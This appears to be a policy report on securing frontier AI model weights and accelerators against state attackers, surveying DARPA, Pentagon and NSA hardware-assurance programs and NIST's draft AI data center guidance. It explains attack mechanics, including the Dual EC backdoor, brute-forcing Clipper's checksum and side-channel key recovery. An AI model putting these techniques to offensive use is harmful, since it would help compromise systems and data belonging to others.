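If the factory altered its masks, the templates that print the circuit onto silicon, every chip made with them would have the same flaw, and one careful inspection could find it. Imaging is therefore a reasonable way to check the factory but a poor way to check packaging and transport, where someone could swap individual parts.

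DARPA's IRIS program (Integrity and Reliability of Integrated Circuits) studied chips whose buyers don't have the design files, as is the case for anyone who buys an accelerator. The teams tried to work out what a chip does by examining it, ideally without damaging it. SRI International built an infrared laser microscope that shows a chip's structure and the activity of its transistors, and DARPA gave it to a Navy laboratory in Crane, Indiana, in 2014. An infrared microscope shows less detail as transistors shrink, because the wavelength of the light is many times larger than the transistors.

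SHIELD (Supply Chain Hardware Integrity for Electronics Defense), which DARPA launched in 2014, targeted counterfeit chips. Its teams developed an identity tag, a tenth of a millimeter on each side, for manufacturers to put inside a chip's package. DARPA wanted the tag to cost less than a cent. It would contain an encryption key and sensors that record signs of tampering, and a buyer would hold a reader over the package to check the tag against a server. In 2015, Jin and van Dijk found that an attacker could defeat the example protocol in DARPA's call for proposals, and they published a fix. The idea would suit accelerators, which pass through several countries on their way to a data center. But a SHIELD tag only establishes which package the buyer has, so a chip that had a Trojan added at the original factory would still arrive with a valid tag.

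AISS (Automatic Implementation of Secure Silicon) moved the effort to the design stage. In 2020, DARPA chose teams led by Northrop Grumman and by Synopsys, one of the main suppliers of chip design software, to automate adding defenses against side channels, reverse engineering, counterfeiting and Trojans. An engineer states how much speed, power and chip area the defenses may use, and the software proposes a design within those limits. Of DARPA's four programs, AISS would be the easiest to apply to an accelerator, because chip companies already use Synopsys software and would not have to change factories. DARPA has not published tests of AISS against attackers with a state's resources, and a design tool can't stop tampering after the design is finished.

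### Quantifiable assurance and the Joint Federated Assurance Center

The Department of Defense's *The U.S. Defense Department's New Thinking on Microelectronics Security* (2019) publicly called the Trusted Foundry model outdated and proposed "zero trust," a principle borrowed from network security. Under zero trust, every part is suspect until someone has checked it. In July 2020, the Pentagon began moving advanced custom chips to "quantifiable assurance," a three-step method based on this principle. In 2022, the DoD Inspector General found that officials were still drafting the policy to put the method into effect and that existing rules still required accredited suppliers.

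1. The office that needs the chip lists possible attacks and estimates the risk from each.
2. It chooses countermeasures and justifies the risk that remains.
3. Specialists from the Joint Federated Assurance Center (JFAC), a network of government laboratories, check the analysis and the plan.

Much of the evidence comes from records that factories already keep. An unexplained delay on the production line might mean somebody tampered with a batch, and a count of the wafers (the silicon discs on which plants make chips) might reveal that the plant made extra copies.

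A military GPS receiver had shown that this approach could work. Its chip needed technology that no accredited plant offered. The developers left the sensitive functions out of the design and planned to program them in after manufacture, so that no one at a commercial plant would see them. Getting permission took more than two years. AI companies already do something similar by loading the weights after delivery, but the chip has access to them from then on.

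The Pentagon then tested the method in its Rapid Assured Microelectronics Prototypes program (RAMP). Microsoft led the second phase, in which BAE Systems and Raytheon designed three chips. Intel and GlobalFoundries manufactured them on 16 nm and 12 nm processes. Coleman's panel found that the companies already collected all the requested data except country of origin. Sharing the data was much harder because suppliers of design software and licensed circuit blocks restricted who could see the results. RAMP tested only the lowest of three planned assurance levels and did not cover packaging.

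The panel supported the method but objected to its name, because assurance can be judged from evidence but not measured. It found that the work was still at the prototype stage, with fewer than four full-time staff on the pilot programs. It also recommended keeping the Trusted Foundry for classified designs. Its most useful finding for AI was that the risk of tampering with custom military chips is high in design, packaging, testing and configuration, but medium to low in making masks and wafers. The government had concentrated its protection on the factory, even though leading-edge plants are highly automated and record so much data that a hidden change would be extremely hard to make.

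That judgment deserves some caution because the panel included people from the semiconductor industry, which would benefit from fewer controls on its plants. The panel's ratings also assume a factory that is trying to keep attackers out. A state that gained control of the factory's owners would find an attack much easier.

JFAC would be an obvious body to examine accelerators, but it has struggled with its existing work. The Pentagon told Congress about the new center in testimony (Gudger, 2015). Its hardware laboratories belong to the NSA, the Navy, the Air Force and the Army, which have separate chains of command. The inspector general found that nobody could settle competing requests when the laboratories were short of capacity. The Pentagon missed Congress's January 2021 deadline for new security standards, and in April 2021 the NSA declined to help lead the effort because it couldn't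 expand quickly enough. The panel later concluded that JFAC lacked the staff and structure to support military programs properly. IFP has proposed that JFAC also develop ways to audit AI companies' software, which it could not do well without many more people.

In August 2026, the NSA released a catalog of threats to custom chips and a guide to the lowest assurance level, the first of three guides it plans. Rambus, a company that sells security technology for chips, notes that the guide does not replace the older rule, so military programs must still use accredited suppliers for custom chips unless they request a waiver. The guide mainly covers packages with a single chip. An AI accelerator has several chips in one package and runs firmware, both of which are outside the guide's main scope.

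### What the larger programs fund

The Pentagon also spends much larger sums on American chip production and research, partly through the CHIPS Act of 2022.

| Program | Money | Purpose | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| GlobalFoundries contract | Up to $3.1 billion over ten years | Accredited production at 12 nm and older nodes | Began in 2023 |
| Trusted and Assured Microelectronics, which supports JFAC | $509 million requested for fiscal year 2022 | Assurance methods, secure design and access to plants | First guide for custom chips published in August 2026 |
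| RAMP | $24.5 million for the first phase | Pilot designs for quantifiable assurance | Second phase scheduled to end in August 2023 |
| Microelectronics Commons | $2 billion for fiscal years 2023 to 2027 | Eight regional hubs that move research into production | In its last years of planned funding |
| Secure Enclave | About $3.2 billion | Leading-edge production for the government at Intel | Tied since 2025 to the government's stake in Intel |

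The Microelectronics Commons pays for AI chips but has not made the security of data center accelerators a priority. The projects in the Department of Defense's *Artificial Intelligence Hardware (AI HW) Projects* receive $1.6 million to $8.7 million each, and most aim for low power use in drones, satellites and sensors. A separate project is building a secure module around a commercial GPU. The most relevant work on inspection is a $0.99 million Army study in the department's *Secure Edge/Internet of Things (SE IoT) Projects*, which surveys advanced multi-chip packages, their known weaknesses and the tools for testing them. Such a survey comes near the start of a research program.

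The Secure Enclave program comes closest to replacing what the Pentagon lost when IBM left chip manufacturing. The government announced the award to Intel in September 2024, to expand trusted production of leading-edge chips in the United States. In August 2025, the government used the Secure Enclave money and unpaid CHIPS Act grants to take a stake of about 10 percent in Intel, which still had to deliver the program. NVIDIA took part in a related effort, RAMP-C, which prepared Intel's most advanced process for outside customers. An accelerator would benefit only if its designer moved production to Intel, which would require a new physical design and carry the risk that Intel could not match TSMC's quality and volume.

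### Following a Blackwell accelerator through production

The programs are far from covering a real product such as Blackwell. The risk ratings below come from Coleman's panel and apply to custom military chips, so they are only a rough guide for Blackwell. The last column is a judgment based on each program's published scope.

| Step | Who does it | Risk of tampering | What the programs could check |
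|---|---|---|---|
| Design | NVIDIA, with licensed circuit blocks and other companies' software | High | Design records, if NVIDIA shares them; AISS tools could strengthen later designs |
| Masks and wafers | TSMC, in Taiwan and recently also in Arizona | Medium to low | Factory records, if TSMC shares them; images of small areas |
| Memory | Mainly SK Hynix and Micron, mostly in Asia | Not rated | Nothing at present |
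| Packaging | TSMC, mostly in Taiwan | High | Very little; a tag like SHIELD's could reveal later swaps |
| Testing | TSMC and contractors | High | Test records, if the companies share them |
| Firmware and configuration | NVIDIA, server makers and the data center's operator | High | Little; the work on verified software is more relevant |

The Pentagon's own rules exclude most AI accelerators from its trusted chip programs. The trusted supplier policy, which Chesebrough reproduces, applies to chips designed, made or tailored for a specific military use. A Blackwell accelerator is an ordinary commercial product even when the Pentagon buys it. Coleman's panel found that quantifiable assurance also left out off-the-shelf parts, although the Pentagon buys more of these than anything else.

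Memory is probably the most serious omission for protecting weights. Each Blackwell accelerator has eight stacks of memory chips, and all the data in a stack passes through a chip at its base. A malicious base chip could read every weight stored above it unless the accelerator encrypted the data first. The chip would still have to get the weights past any limits on outgoing traffic, although a short encryption key could leak through a side channel.

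Access to the evidence may be easier to arrange for AI than it was for the military. RAMP showed that most of the necessary records already exist, and AI companies buy enough accelerators to ask for those records in their contracts. NVIDIA and TSMC would still resist showing competitors or governments their processes in detail, so the records would probably have to go to a small group of independent examiners under strict confidentiality.

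SL5 would also require more than the Pentagon has required of its own chips. Coleman's panel knew of no military program that had manufactured chips to reduce risk regardless of cost, and RAMP met only the lowest assurance level. The panel recommended spending first on design, packaging, testing and configuration. For accelerators, memory belongs on that list too, and new research in these areas would probably do more to protect the weights than another trusted factory.

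## How does the NSA's defensive research reach private companies?

The Pentagon's chip programs mostly check parts made by others, while the NSA designs security equipment for the US government and can have its own professional attackers test it. Some of this work has reached private companies, with very mixed results. Software that the agency gave away now runs on billions of phones, but most of the telephone scramblers built around a chip it designed in the 1990s ended up unopened in storage. The equipment and knowledge that would help most against a foreign intelligence service have largely stayed inside the government.

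### SELinux: giving the code away

On an ordinary Linux system, the owner of a file decides who else may read it, and a program has all the rights of the person who started it. An attacker who takes over a program started by the administrator can therefore open any file. Security-Enhanced Linux (SELinux) gives every program and file a label, and a central policy lists which program labels may access which file labels. On an AI company's server, the policy could let one program open the weights and refuse every other program, including those the administrator starts.

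The NSA developed the design in the 1990s with Secure Computing Corporation, a company that grew out of Honeywell's LOCK project. According to O'Reilly's *SELinux History*, the researchers began with mathematical proofs about the design, then worked with a University of Utah team to build a prototype in Fluke, a research operating system. Hardly anyone outside research used Fluke, so the agency moved the design to Linux and published the code in December 2000. *Integrating Flexible Support for Security Policies into the Linux Operating System* (Loscocco and Smalley, 2000) explains that the aim was to transfer the technology to more developers and users.

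After publishing SELinux, the NSA had to adapt it before it could enter the standard version of Linux. In 2001 Linus Torvalds, who leads Linux development, declined to choose among several rival security designs and asked for a general interface that any of them could use. According to CentOS's *SELinux, an Implementation of Flask*, the resulting changes ranged from coding practices to the way SELinux interacted with the kernel. Red Hat's *Brief Background and History of SELinux* describes much of this as joint work by the NSA, Red Hat (which sells Linux to businesses) and outside developers. SELinux entered the standard kernel in 2003. The NSA released a version for Android in 2012, and by the end of 2014 Google was enforcing SELinux rules on every program in new versions of Android.

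The transfer of SELinux took 14 years, and it succeeded partly because companies could check the code themselves instead of trusting the NSA. Red Hat and Google also had commercial reasons to finish the work, and the agency's engineers stayed with the project long after the first release. But SELinux runs inside the Linux kernel, so an attacker who finds a serious kernel flaw can switch it off. SELinux is a useful layer of defense for an AI company but would not stop a top-priority state operation.

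### STU-III: a product with a guaranteed buyer

The NSA's most successful hardware transfer was a secure telephone. The agency's first model for ordinary lines, the STU-I, cost $35,000. Crypto Museum's *STU-III* gives the price of its successor, the STU-II, as $13,000, well above the $2,500 to $5,000 the agency had planned, and says about 10,000 were delivered. Most officials kept using ordinary telephones, which foreign services could tap.

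For the third generation of secure telephones, the NSA paid five companies $1 million each for a six-month design competition. *U.S. Selects Three to Produce and Service New Secure Telephones* (Burnham, 1985) reported that the agency chose AT&T, Motorola and RCA, and that testing prototypes and developing production lines would cost another $44 million. The target price was $2,000 per telephone. The companies could plan to produce in large numbers because the agency expected to put the telephones in the offices of 500,000 officials and military contractors.

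Production of the STU-III telephone began in 1987, and Crypto Museum estimates that the three companies made more than 200,000. At $2,000 each, sales would have been at least $400 million, about eight times the announced development cost. Their telephones had to work with each other, so buyers were not tied to one supplier. The NSA also contributed decades of research on turning speech into a small stream of digits. *History of Secure Voice Coding*, an article in an NSA journal, traces the STU telephones to a computer simulation from 1974, 13 years before production began.

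The private market for the STU-III never developed. Officials had spoken of a total market of perhaps 2.6 million telephones, many of them in corporate offices, but Crypto Museum reports that the versions with lower-grade encryption for other customers failed commercially. Businesses were no more willing to pay for protection against foreign spies than they had been when vendors offered them computers with high Orange Book ratings. The STU-III program did not depend on private buyers because government demand was large enough.

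A similar guarantee would do less for AI accelerators. $400 million buys about 13,000 of them at $30,000 each, and one frontier cluster can contain 100,000. The government would have to combine its order with those of the AI companies, or pay the chip maker's development costs directly.

### NetTop and the High Assurance Platform: licensing

In 1999 an advisory board told the NSA that commercial products had become dominant in the government's most sensitive systems and were not secure enough. The board gave the agency's researchers one year to find a solution. They combined SELinux with virtual machine software from VMware, then a young company. The resulting system, NetTop, let an analyst have a top secret desktop in one window and a secret desktop in another, with no path for data between them.

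*NetTop Eight Years Later* (Meushaw and Simard, 2008) describes two early security tests of NetTop. In the first, seven NSA evaluators spent ten weeks trying to break out of one virtual machine into another or into the underlying system. They managed only to crash the virtual machine they were in. A group of 15 trainee network specialists then attacked NetTop for 12 weeks, some of them confident of finding "holes big enough to drive a truck through." They recommended improvements but found no fatal flaw. Meushaw and Simard invented NetTop, so they had an interest in a favorable account, but they are frank about what happened next.

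The NSA patented NetTop, registered the name as a trademark and looked for companies to sell it. Negotiating the first license, with Hewlett-Packard, took almost two years. A second license, with Trusted Computer Solutions, took two more years. The agency hoped that sales to private companies would lower the price for the government. But both licensees sold mainly to military and intelligence customers and earned much of their money from services, so they had little reason to make the product cheap. By 2008 the government was using several thousand copies, and there was almost no commercial market.

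The NSA's own organization caused much of the delay. The directorate that produced its security equipment thought NetTop fell short of its usual standards and was slow to support it. Approval for classified use took more than three and a half years, and covered only the separation of top secret from secret networks. The intelligence agencies then required another approval. The NSA did not become a large customer either, because it had outsourced its office computing to contractors whose terms did not fit NetTop.

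Its successor, the High Assurance Platform, had similar trouble. This design also checked each computer at startup. A security chip recorded measurements of the machine's software and settings, and a server compared them with the expected values before letting the machine onto the network. According to Dark Reading's *NSA Winds Down Secure Virtualization Platform Development*, one company's version spent 18 months in government approval, and by then its parts were a generation old. In early tests, some machines took 40 minutes to start. The NSA canceled a planned third release because commercial products had begun to offer similar features.

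The NSA's work on checking NetTop's integrity grew into the research field of measurement and attestation, and today's confidential computing depends on the same kind of check. The agency also gained experience with commercial partners. However, an 18-month approval process could take up a whole product generation for an AI accelerator.

### Commercial Solutions for Classified: two locks from different makers

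The NSA then found a much faster way to approve commercial products. Its strongest encryption devices carry a "Type 1" certification, which according to FedTech (2021) is for systems that need the most stringent protection for classified information. Certifying such a device takes years. Under a program called Commercial Solutions for Classified, an agency can instead use two ordinary commercial products in series, so an attacker has to defeat both.

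If an attacker has a 10 percent chance of knowing a usable flaw in each of two products, and the flaws are independent, the chance of knowing a flaw in both is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 percent. If the products share a software library or a chip, that chance could be close to 10 percent again, so the products need to be built from different components.

The NSA publishes standard designs for mobile devices, on-site wireless networks, links between sites, and stored data, and reviews all four twice a year. An agency picks parts from an approved list, follows the design, and registers the result. Independent laboratories have already tested the parts, which saves much of the work that slowed down the High Assurance Platform. NSA policy makes this program the first option to consider, though the NSA keeps government-built equipment for needs that commercial products can't meet.

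This is the easiest of the NSA's methods for an AI company to copy, since the designs are public. Thiergart and colleagues copied it in their draft SL5 standard, which requires two encryption devices from different suppliers on every link between sites. They leave open whether even several devices in series would keep out the strongest states. They would prefer Type 1 equipment if the government made it available.

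The method covers data that is moving or stored. The design for stored data protects a device only while it is switched off or nobody has logged in. It does not protect weights in use, because the chip cannot calculate with them until both layers of encryption are removed.

### Clipper: protection with a government key

In 1992 AT&T announced a $1,000 device that encrypted calls on an ordinary telephone. The business unit that made the STU-III designed the device and reused some STU-III features in it, so military technology was reaching the public without a government program. The device used DES, the standard public cipher of the time, and officials worried that criminals would use the device to escape wiretaps.

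The NSA hurriedly designed a replacement chip called Clipper. Blaze (2011), who worked at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, writes in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* that the government persuaded AT&T to recall the original model and use Clipper in a new one, in return for the promise of a large order. A memo on the website of the privacy group EPIC (1993) shows a plan to buy 9,000 devices for $9 million.

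The Clipper chip used a strong, secret cipher with an 80-bit key. At the start of each call, the chip sent a 128-bit field containing a copy of the call's key, encrypted so that the government could recover it. Two federal agencies would each hold half of the number needed to recover the key. A receiving chip would not decrypt the call until it had checked this field.

In 1994 Blaze found that the check relied on a 16-bit checksum, so a random field had a 1 in 65,536 chance of passing. He could have a computer try false fields until the chip accepted one, and the call would then have strong encryption that the government could not undo. The cipher was sound, but there was a flaw in the part of the design that served the government rather than the customer, and an outsider found it within about a year of the announcement.

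Clipper probably would have failed anyway. Few people wanted to pay for encryption that the government could read, and foreign buyers had even less reason to. *A Milestone in Encryption Control* lists four explanations for the failure from earlier research: industry's fears for its growth abroad, legal challenges, conflict in domestic lawmaking, and the spread of public knowledge about encryption. It finds that nobody has settled how much each contributed. The project was over by 1996. According to *Inside AT&T TSD-3600E Telephone Security Device (Clipper Chip)*, on Flickr, the government was the only major customer, and most of its devices were still in their boxes more than ten years later.

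AI companies also sell to foreign customers. If the government supplied a sealed device for guarding weights and kept a key to it, those customers would fear for their data, and rival states would try to steal the key. Government purchases would not be enough to overcome these problems, as AT&T discovered.

### What the NSA keeps to itself

Four kinds of defensive technology rarely leave the government.

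TEMPEST is the government's work on stopping equipment from leaking secrets through radio waves and power lines. Some of it is public. Thiergart and colleagues cite an NSA specification that requires shielded enclosures to weaken signals by 100 decibels from 1 kilohertz to 10 gigahertz, so no more than one ten-billionth of a signal's power gets out. Any company with enough money can order such an enclosure. But the NSA has released its main test standard for equipment only in redacted form.

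The Pentagon develops anti-tamper methods to keep an enemy from learning how a captured weapon works. IFP notes that the government has withheld some of these methods because they are sensitive. Commercial security modules already use simpler versions. In one, a fine mesh of wires surrounds a chip, and drilling through the mesh erases the chip's keys.

Only government bodies and their contractors can obtain Type 1 equipment, so an AI company would need a suitable government contract before it could use these devices.

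The NSA knows which flaws its own operators exploit and has often seen how foreign services work. It shares some of this knowledge through public warnings and, more recently, an AI Security Center, and keeps the rest for its own operations. The agency reportedly exploited one flaw in Microsoft Windows for more than five years before someone stole and published its attack program. Within weeks of the publication, in May 2017, other attackers used the program to disable computers in British hospitals and many other places.

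There are two main reasons for the secrecy. Rival states could use a released method to protect their own computers, which the NSA is supposed to break into. A defensive standard can also reveal what the agency can do. If the standard requires equipment to keep its radio emissions below a certain level, for example, a reader can guess how weak a signal the NSA's receivers can pick up.

These reasons are much stronger for some technologies than for others. Unpublished software flaws lose their value as weapons once vendors fix them. But rivals already know how metal shielding works, and a sensor that erases a key can still work even if the attacker knows about it. IFP's proposal to license or release anti-tamper and emission-control technology therefore seems reasonable for older methods, which officials could review one by one.

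### Legal ways to widen access

A cooperative research and development agreement lets a federal laboratory contribute staff, equipment and know-how to joint work with a company, but the laboratory cannot pay the company. The NSA used one to work with VMware on NetTop. Trusted Computer Solutions combined an agreement of this kind with a patent license to build a later version of NetTop, according to LinuxDevices' *Linux thin-client server OS undergoes EAL4 evaluation, pilot testing* (2005). These agreements would suit a chip maker that wanted the NSA's evaluators to attack an early design, but they do not give uncleared employees access to classified information.

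Before sharing classified research with a company, the government has to clear both the people and the site where they work. IFP recommends speeding up clearances for key staff in the AI industry, and Thiergart and colleagues suggest classified contracts as one way to improve vetting. Clearances normally go only to US citizens, but AI and chip companies employ many foreign engineers. Cleared engineers also can't explain a classified weakness to uncleared colleagues, so a company could end up with a few people who know that a design is unsafe but aren't allowed to say why.

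Classified technology can still go into a product that anyone can buy, if the device is hard enough to open. Clipper's cipher was classified, and the chip's tamper-resistant package was supposed to keep it secret. The STU-III's design was safer. One of its designers told Burnham that the system would stay secure even if another country obtained the hardware, because the protection depended on changing keys. AI accelerators should meet the same standard, because companies will install hundreds of thousands of them and a foreign intelligence service will obtain some.

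### Can a company trust an agency that also breaks in?

Everything the NSA offers a company comes from an organization whose larger task is spying, and protecting companies can conflict with that task. In 1985 Walter Deeley, who ran the agency's communications security work, told Burnham that it would accept some loss of intelligence collection to protect American telephones. Asked whether criminals might also escape wiretaps, he replied, "That's a price we'll have to pay." By 1993, when the government introduced Clipper, it was no longer willing to accept losing those wiretaps.

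The history of DES gives companies some reason to trust the agency. IBM designed the cipher in the early 1970s, and the government made it a standard in 1977 after the NSA reviewed it. Nobody would explain how the designers had chosen the cipher's substitution tables, which scramble small groups of bits, so outside experts suspected that the agency had planted a weakness in them. In 1990, Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published a powerful method of attack called differential cryptanalysis and found that the tables resisted it unusually well. Don Coppersmith of IBM revealed in 1994 that his team had known of the method by 1974, had designed the tables to withstand it, and had kept quiet at the NSA's request. According to the NSA's internal history, the agency helped strengthen the tables.

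The same history records that the NSA asked for a 48-bit key, IBM wanted 64 bits, and they settled on 56. That left about 72 quadrillion possible keys, too many for most attackers to try in 1977 but perhaps not for the NSA. In 1998 a civil liberties group built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a DES key in 56 hours. So the NSA helped protect DES against a clever attack, but it also pushed for a key short enough that an organization with enormous computing power might be able to guess it.

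The strongest reason for distrust is Dual EC, a method for generating the random numbers that computers use to make encryption keys. NIST published it as a standard in 2006 with the NSA's backing. It uses two fixed points, *P* and *Q*, on a mathematical curve whose points can be added together. Multiplying a point by a whole number is easy, but working out the number from the result is practically impossible.

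1. The generator holds a secret number *s*. It calculates the point *sQ* and outputs most of that point's first coordinate.
2. It calculates *sP* and uses that point's first coordinate as the next secret number.
3. Suppose someone chose the points so that *P* = *dQ*, and kept *d*. Then *sP* = *d*(*sQ*). Anyone who knows *d* can turn the point behind an output into the next secret number and predict everything that follows.

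The output leaves out 16 bits of the coordinate, so an eavesdropper with *d* has to try at most 65,536 possibilities. Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft pointed out the danger in 2007. In 2013, newspapers reported on documents leaked by the former contractor Edward Snowden, which described an NSA effort to influence encryption standards. NIST withdrew its support for Dual EC the following year. Reuters reported that the security company RSA had received $10 million in a contract that made Dual EC the default in one of its products. RSA denied knowingly weakening its products.

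The design allows such a back door and the NSA promoted it, and both facts are documented. Most cryptographers also accept that the agency kept *d*, but this is an inference. Dual EC was also a public standard, so publication alone does not make a design trustworthy. SELinux has no unexplained constants, and its users can read and change every rule. Companies should require the same of any NSA design for AI hardware, including a full account of how the designers chose each number.

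Other countries can also exploit a hidden weakness. In 2015 the network equipment maker Juniper discovered that intruders had altered its products years earlier. Juniper had used Dual EC with its own value of *Q*, and the intruders had replaced that value with theirs, which would have let them decrypt customers' traffic.

In 2015 the NSA's research director, Michael Wertheimer, publicly called it regrettable that the agency had kept supporting Dual EC after the 2007 warning, but he did not say whether the agency had held the secret number. The NSA also argues more generally that people who break systems are the best at protecting them. DES supports this claim, since the NSA could help strengthen the cipher only because it already knew about the attack.

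A review group appointed by President Obama recommended in December 2013 that the NSA's defensive side become a separate agency and that the government stop undermining encryption standards. The White House did not split the agency, and in 2016 the NSA merged its defensive and spying directorates. In 2019 it created a Cybersecurity Directorate, which again gave defense its own leadership. Germany separated the two tasks in 1991, when it moved computer security from its foreign intelligence service to a civilian office. A separate office is easier for companies to trust, but it learns less about attacks unless the spies agree to share what they know.

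An AI company can reduce its need to trust the NSA for encrypted links by putting an NSA-designed encryption device in series with one that the agency had no part in, each with its own independently generated keys. A back door in the NSA-designed device would then expose only data that the other device had already encrypted. For a chip that has to work with readable weights, the company would need outside experts to examine the design.

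### Which missing capabilities probably exist in secret?

The government has run classified data centers for years, including commercial clouds built for the intelligence agencies. These data centers rely on guarded buildings, cleared staff and separate networks, so the government has had much less reason than an AI company to build accelerators that keep secrets from the people who operate them. The middle column of the table below shows what public sources document. The last column is an inference from that evidence and from what each agency has needed.

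| Missing capability | Documented | Inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Hardened accelerators | Military anti-tamper methods exist, and the government has withheld some from industry | Usable sensors and key-erasing circuits probably exist; a hardened data center accelerator probably does not |
| Confidential computing across a cluster | The NSA has researched ways to check a computer's integrity since NetTop | Probably nothing that covers thousands of linked accelerators |
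| Verified software | The NSA certifies encryption devices and guards between networks | Well-tested small components probably exist, but not for AI software |
| Trusted supply chain | The Pentagon has accredited factories and inspection laboratories | Intelligence about compromised suppliers probably exists; a full set of trusted AI parts does not |
| Secure facilities | Governments build and run shielded sites for top secret material | The full emission limits and test methods exist, though probably not adapted to the power and cooling of an AI cluster |
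| Screened staff | Government clearances draw on records that companies cannot see | Files on foreign recruitment attempts probably exist and would improve vetting |

The inference about accelerators is the least certain, because a classified program could have started recently without any public sign. The NSA's knowledge of how states attack chips and data centers is probably more useful to AI companies than any finished device. Its evaluators could apply much of that knowledge by testing a company's design and reporting what to change, without explaining how they found each flaw.

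## Which public programs now aim at AI chips and AI data centers?

The NSA and the older research programs worked mostly on telephones, office computers, aircraft and custom military chips. Several US agencies now have projects that name AI chips or AI data centers. No publicly described project is meant to build defenses that would protect a frontier model's weights from a top-priority state operation. The closest work is on security standards, which come without research money. A classified DARPA program called Bordeaux could be an exception, but DARPA suspended bidding in June 2026.

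### The tasks in the AI Action Plan

The White House set much of this agenda in July 2025 with America's AI Action Plan. It asked the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and NIST to create technical standards for high-security AI data centers. It also told agencies to help American AI developers protect their work from hackers and disloyal employees. Finally, it put DARPA in charge of a technology development program, working with CAISI and the National Science Foundation (NSF), a major funder of university research.

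DARPA's task is the only one of these that calls for new technology, and it has little to do with secrecy. It covers AI interpretability, AI control and adversarial robustness, which all concern how a model behaves while its owner is running it. To secure the weights, the plan relied on standards and cooperation. That could work for protections that companies can already buy, but SL5 requires several that nobody sells.

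The plan put the data center standards under a heading about military and intelligence use, because the government expects to run AI models on its own secret data. Such a data center would also protect the weights, since they sit in the same machines. But its users would be cleared officials on closed networks, while an AI company has to answer requests from millions of strangers.

### NIST's draft and CAISI's framework

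In July 2026, NIST published a first analysis, *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), as draft Special Publication 800-239. It starts from NIST's earlier guidance for scientific supercomputers and examines how AI data centers differ.

Both kinds of site have four zones. The computing zone contains the accelerators, the storage zone holds data and models, and administrators run the site from the management zone. The access zone connects the site to the outside world. It has many more functions in an AI data center, where a gateway takes in requests from outside applications, counts the tokens they use, and filters out sensitive or harmful content. The draft notes that some high-security sites could also limit the rate of traffic through their gateways, the measure RAND's experts disagreed on.

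Guo and Tomlinson name model theft as a major threat and call for separate security requirements for raw data, intermediate data and models, including their weights. They also count AI agents as insiders, because agents act on their own with access the company has given them. The clusters are so large that hardware fails daily and sometimes hourly, which makes the site harder to monitor. Spare parts and the people who install them are always coming and going, which gives intruders frequent opportunities.

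The draft covers only the computing environment and leaves the site, building, power and cooling systems, suppliers and staff to a related project. It therefore excludes three of the six capabilities that SL5 lacks: a trusted supply chain, secure facilities and screened staff. NIST accepted comments until September 25, 2026, and describes the security framework for the whole data center as work in progress.

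Tomlinson, who works at CAISI, presented that framework at a NIST workshop on July 22 and 23, 2026. The agenda, published by NIST (2026), shows how much of the detailed work comes from outside the government:

- Lisa Thiergart of the SL5 Task Force presented its draft standard as an overlay, which adjusts an existing catalog of security controls for a particular use.
- Jair Aguirre of RAND presented a standard for SL3.
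- Luis Cosio, also from the SL5 group, presented AI705. It adapts the intelligence agencies' rules for secure rooms to AI data centers and covers protection against emissions.
- Speakers from Qualcomm and Hewlett Packard Enterprise discussed confidential computing, including a version for memory chips that do some of the calculation themselves.

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence gave the opening remarks, and staff from the Pentagon's supercomputing program chaired several sessions, so the agencies that know most about state attackers at least took part. The agenda does not show which of RAND's levels CAISI's framework will require. A framework at SL3 would mostly write down what careful companies already do, while one at SL5 would contain requirements that no product can yet meet, and somebody would have to pay for the missing research.

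NIST's guidance is voluntary for private companies, and the Orange Book showed that a demanding standard achieves little when nobody has promised to buy products that meet it. A common standard could still help the few companies that buy most accelerators, because they could all give chip makers the same list of requirements.

CAISI also works directly with AI companies, mainly to test their models. In May 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let government evaluators examine models before release. According to *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026), CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, and developers often supplied versions with their safeguards reduced or removed. These tests measure what a model can do in the wrong hands rather than how hard it would be to steal, although the agreements might give CAISI a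 starting point for asking about theft.

### GUARD: a guard chip for GPUs in the field

GUARD, a small project, is the closest public project to a hardened accelerator. It is part of the Microelectronics Commons, the Pentagon's network of regional chip hubs, and the Department of Defense puts its budget at $4.8 million. Northrop Grumman leads the work, Battelle does security modeling, and the University of Maryland looks for weaknesses. The team pairs commercial NVIDIA GPUs with what the Pentagon calls a root of security, a trusted component that controls whether the GPU may handle anything secret.

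1. The root of security protects stored data, which could include a model's weights.
2. When someone switches the device on, the root of security checks whether the environment is safe.
3. If the check succeeds, it allows the GPU to process the sensitive data. From then on, NVIDIA's own features, such as encrypted memory and confidential computing, do much of the work.

The team is also developing defenses against side-channel attacks during startup. An attacker who has captured a device can restart it as often as they like and measure its power use each time, so they can eventually recover a key that leaks a little at every start.

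GUARD is for the "tactical edge," the military's term for equipment that soldiers, vehicles and aircraft carry into the field. This equipment has to be small, light and cheap to run. It also needs protection against physical attack, because it is unguarded and an enemy may capture it. A data center has guards and fences, but its technicians can touch the machines, so it needs some of the same protection. A root of security that released the weights only to unaltered machines would be useful in both places.

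The design would need much more work before it suited a cluster. Each accelerator would have to check its neighbors as well as itself, and the links between them would need protection too. The frequent hardware failures that Guo and Tomlinson describe would be another difficulty. If every replacement accelerator has to pass a slow security check, operators will want a way to skip it, and an attacker could use that shortcut.

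NVIDIA's role in the project may matter more than the budget suggests, because outsiders have very little information about the company's confidential computing. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) describes piecing the system together from fragmentary public information, since only one software module was open source. The researchers had to make informed guesses about components they could not test, but they still found security weaknesses and reported them to NVIDIA. *GPU Unified Architecture for Resilient Defense (GUARD)* (2026), a fact sheet from MMEC, the Midwest hub that manages the project, lists NVIDIA as a partner for technical consultation. That should spare the team some of the guesswork, though advising is a much smaller commitment than changing a chip.

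The Pentagon expects GUARD to raise the combination of a GPU and a root of security from TRL 2 or 3 to TRL 5, where the parts work together in fairly realistic conditions. That rating would apply to a single module in the field, so a data center version would still be at an earlier stage.

### Smaller chip security projects

Three other projects in the Microelectronics Commons address parts of the same problem.

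Idaho Scientific has $7.8 million over three years to build a secure processor as a chiplet, a small chip that shares a package with others. The processor is meant to stop malicious code and attempts to read memory through other devices or after a shutdown. The Pentagon mentions data servers as a possible commercial use. For an AI company, such a chiplet might hold the keys and manage access to an accelerator, but it could not run the model.

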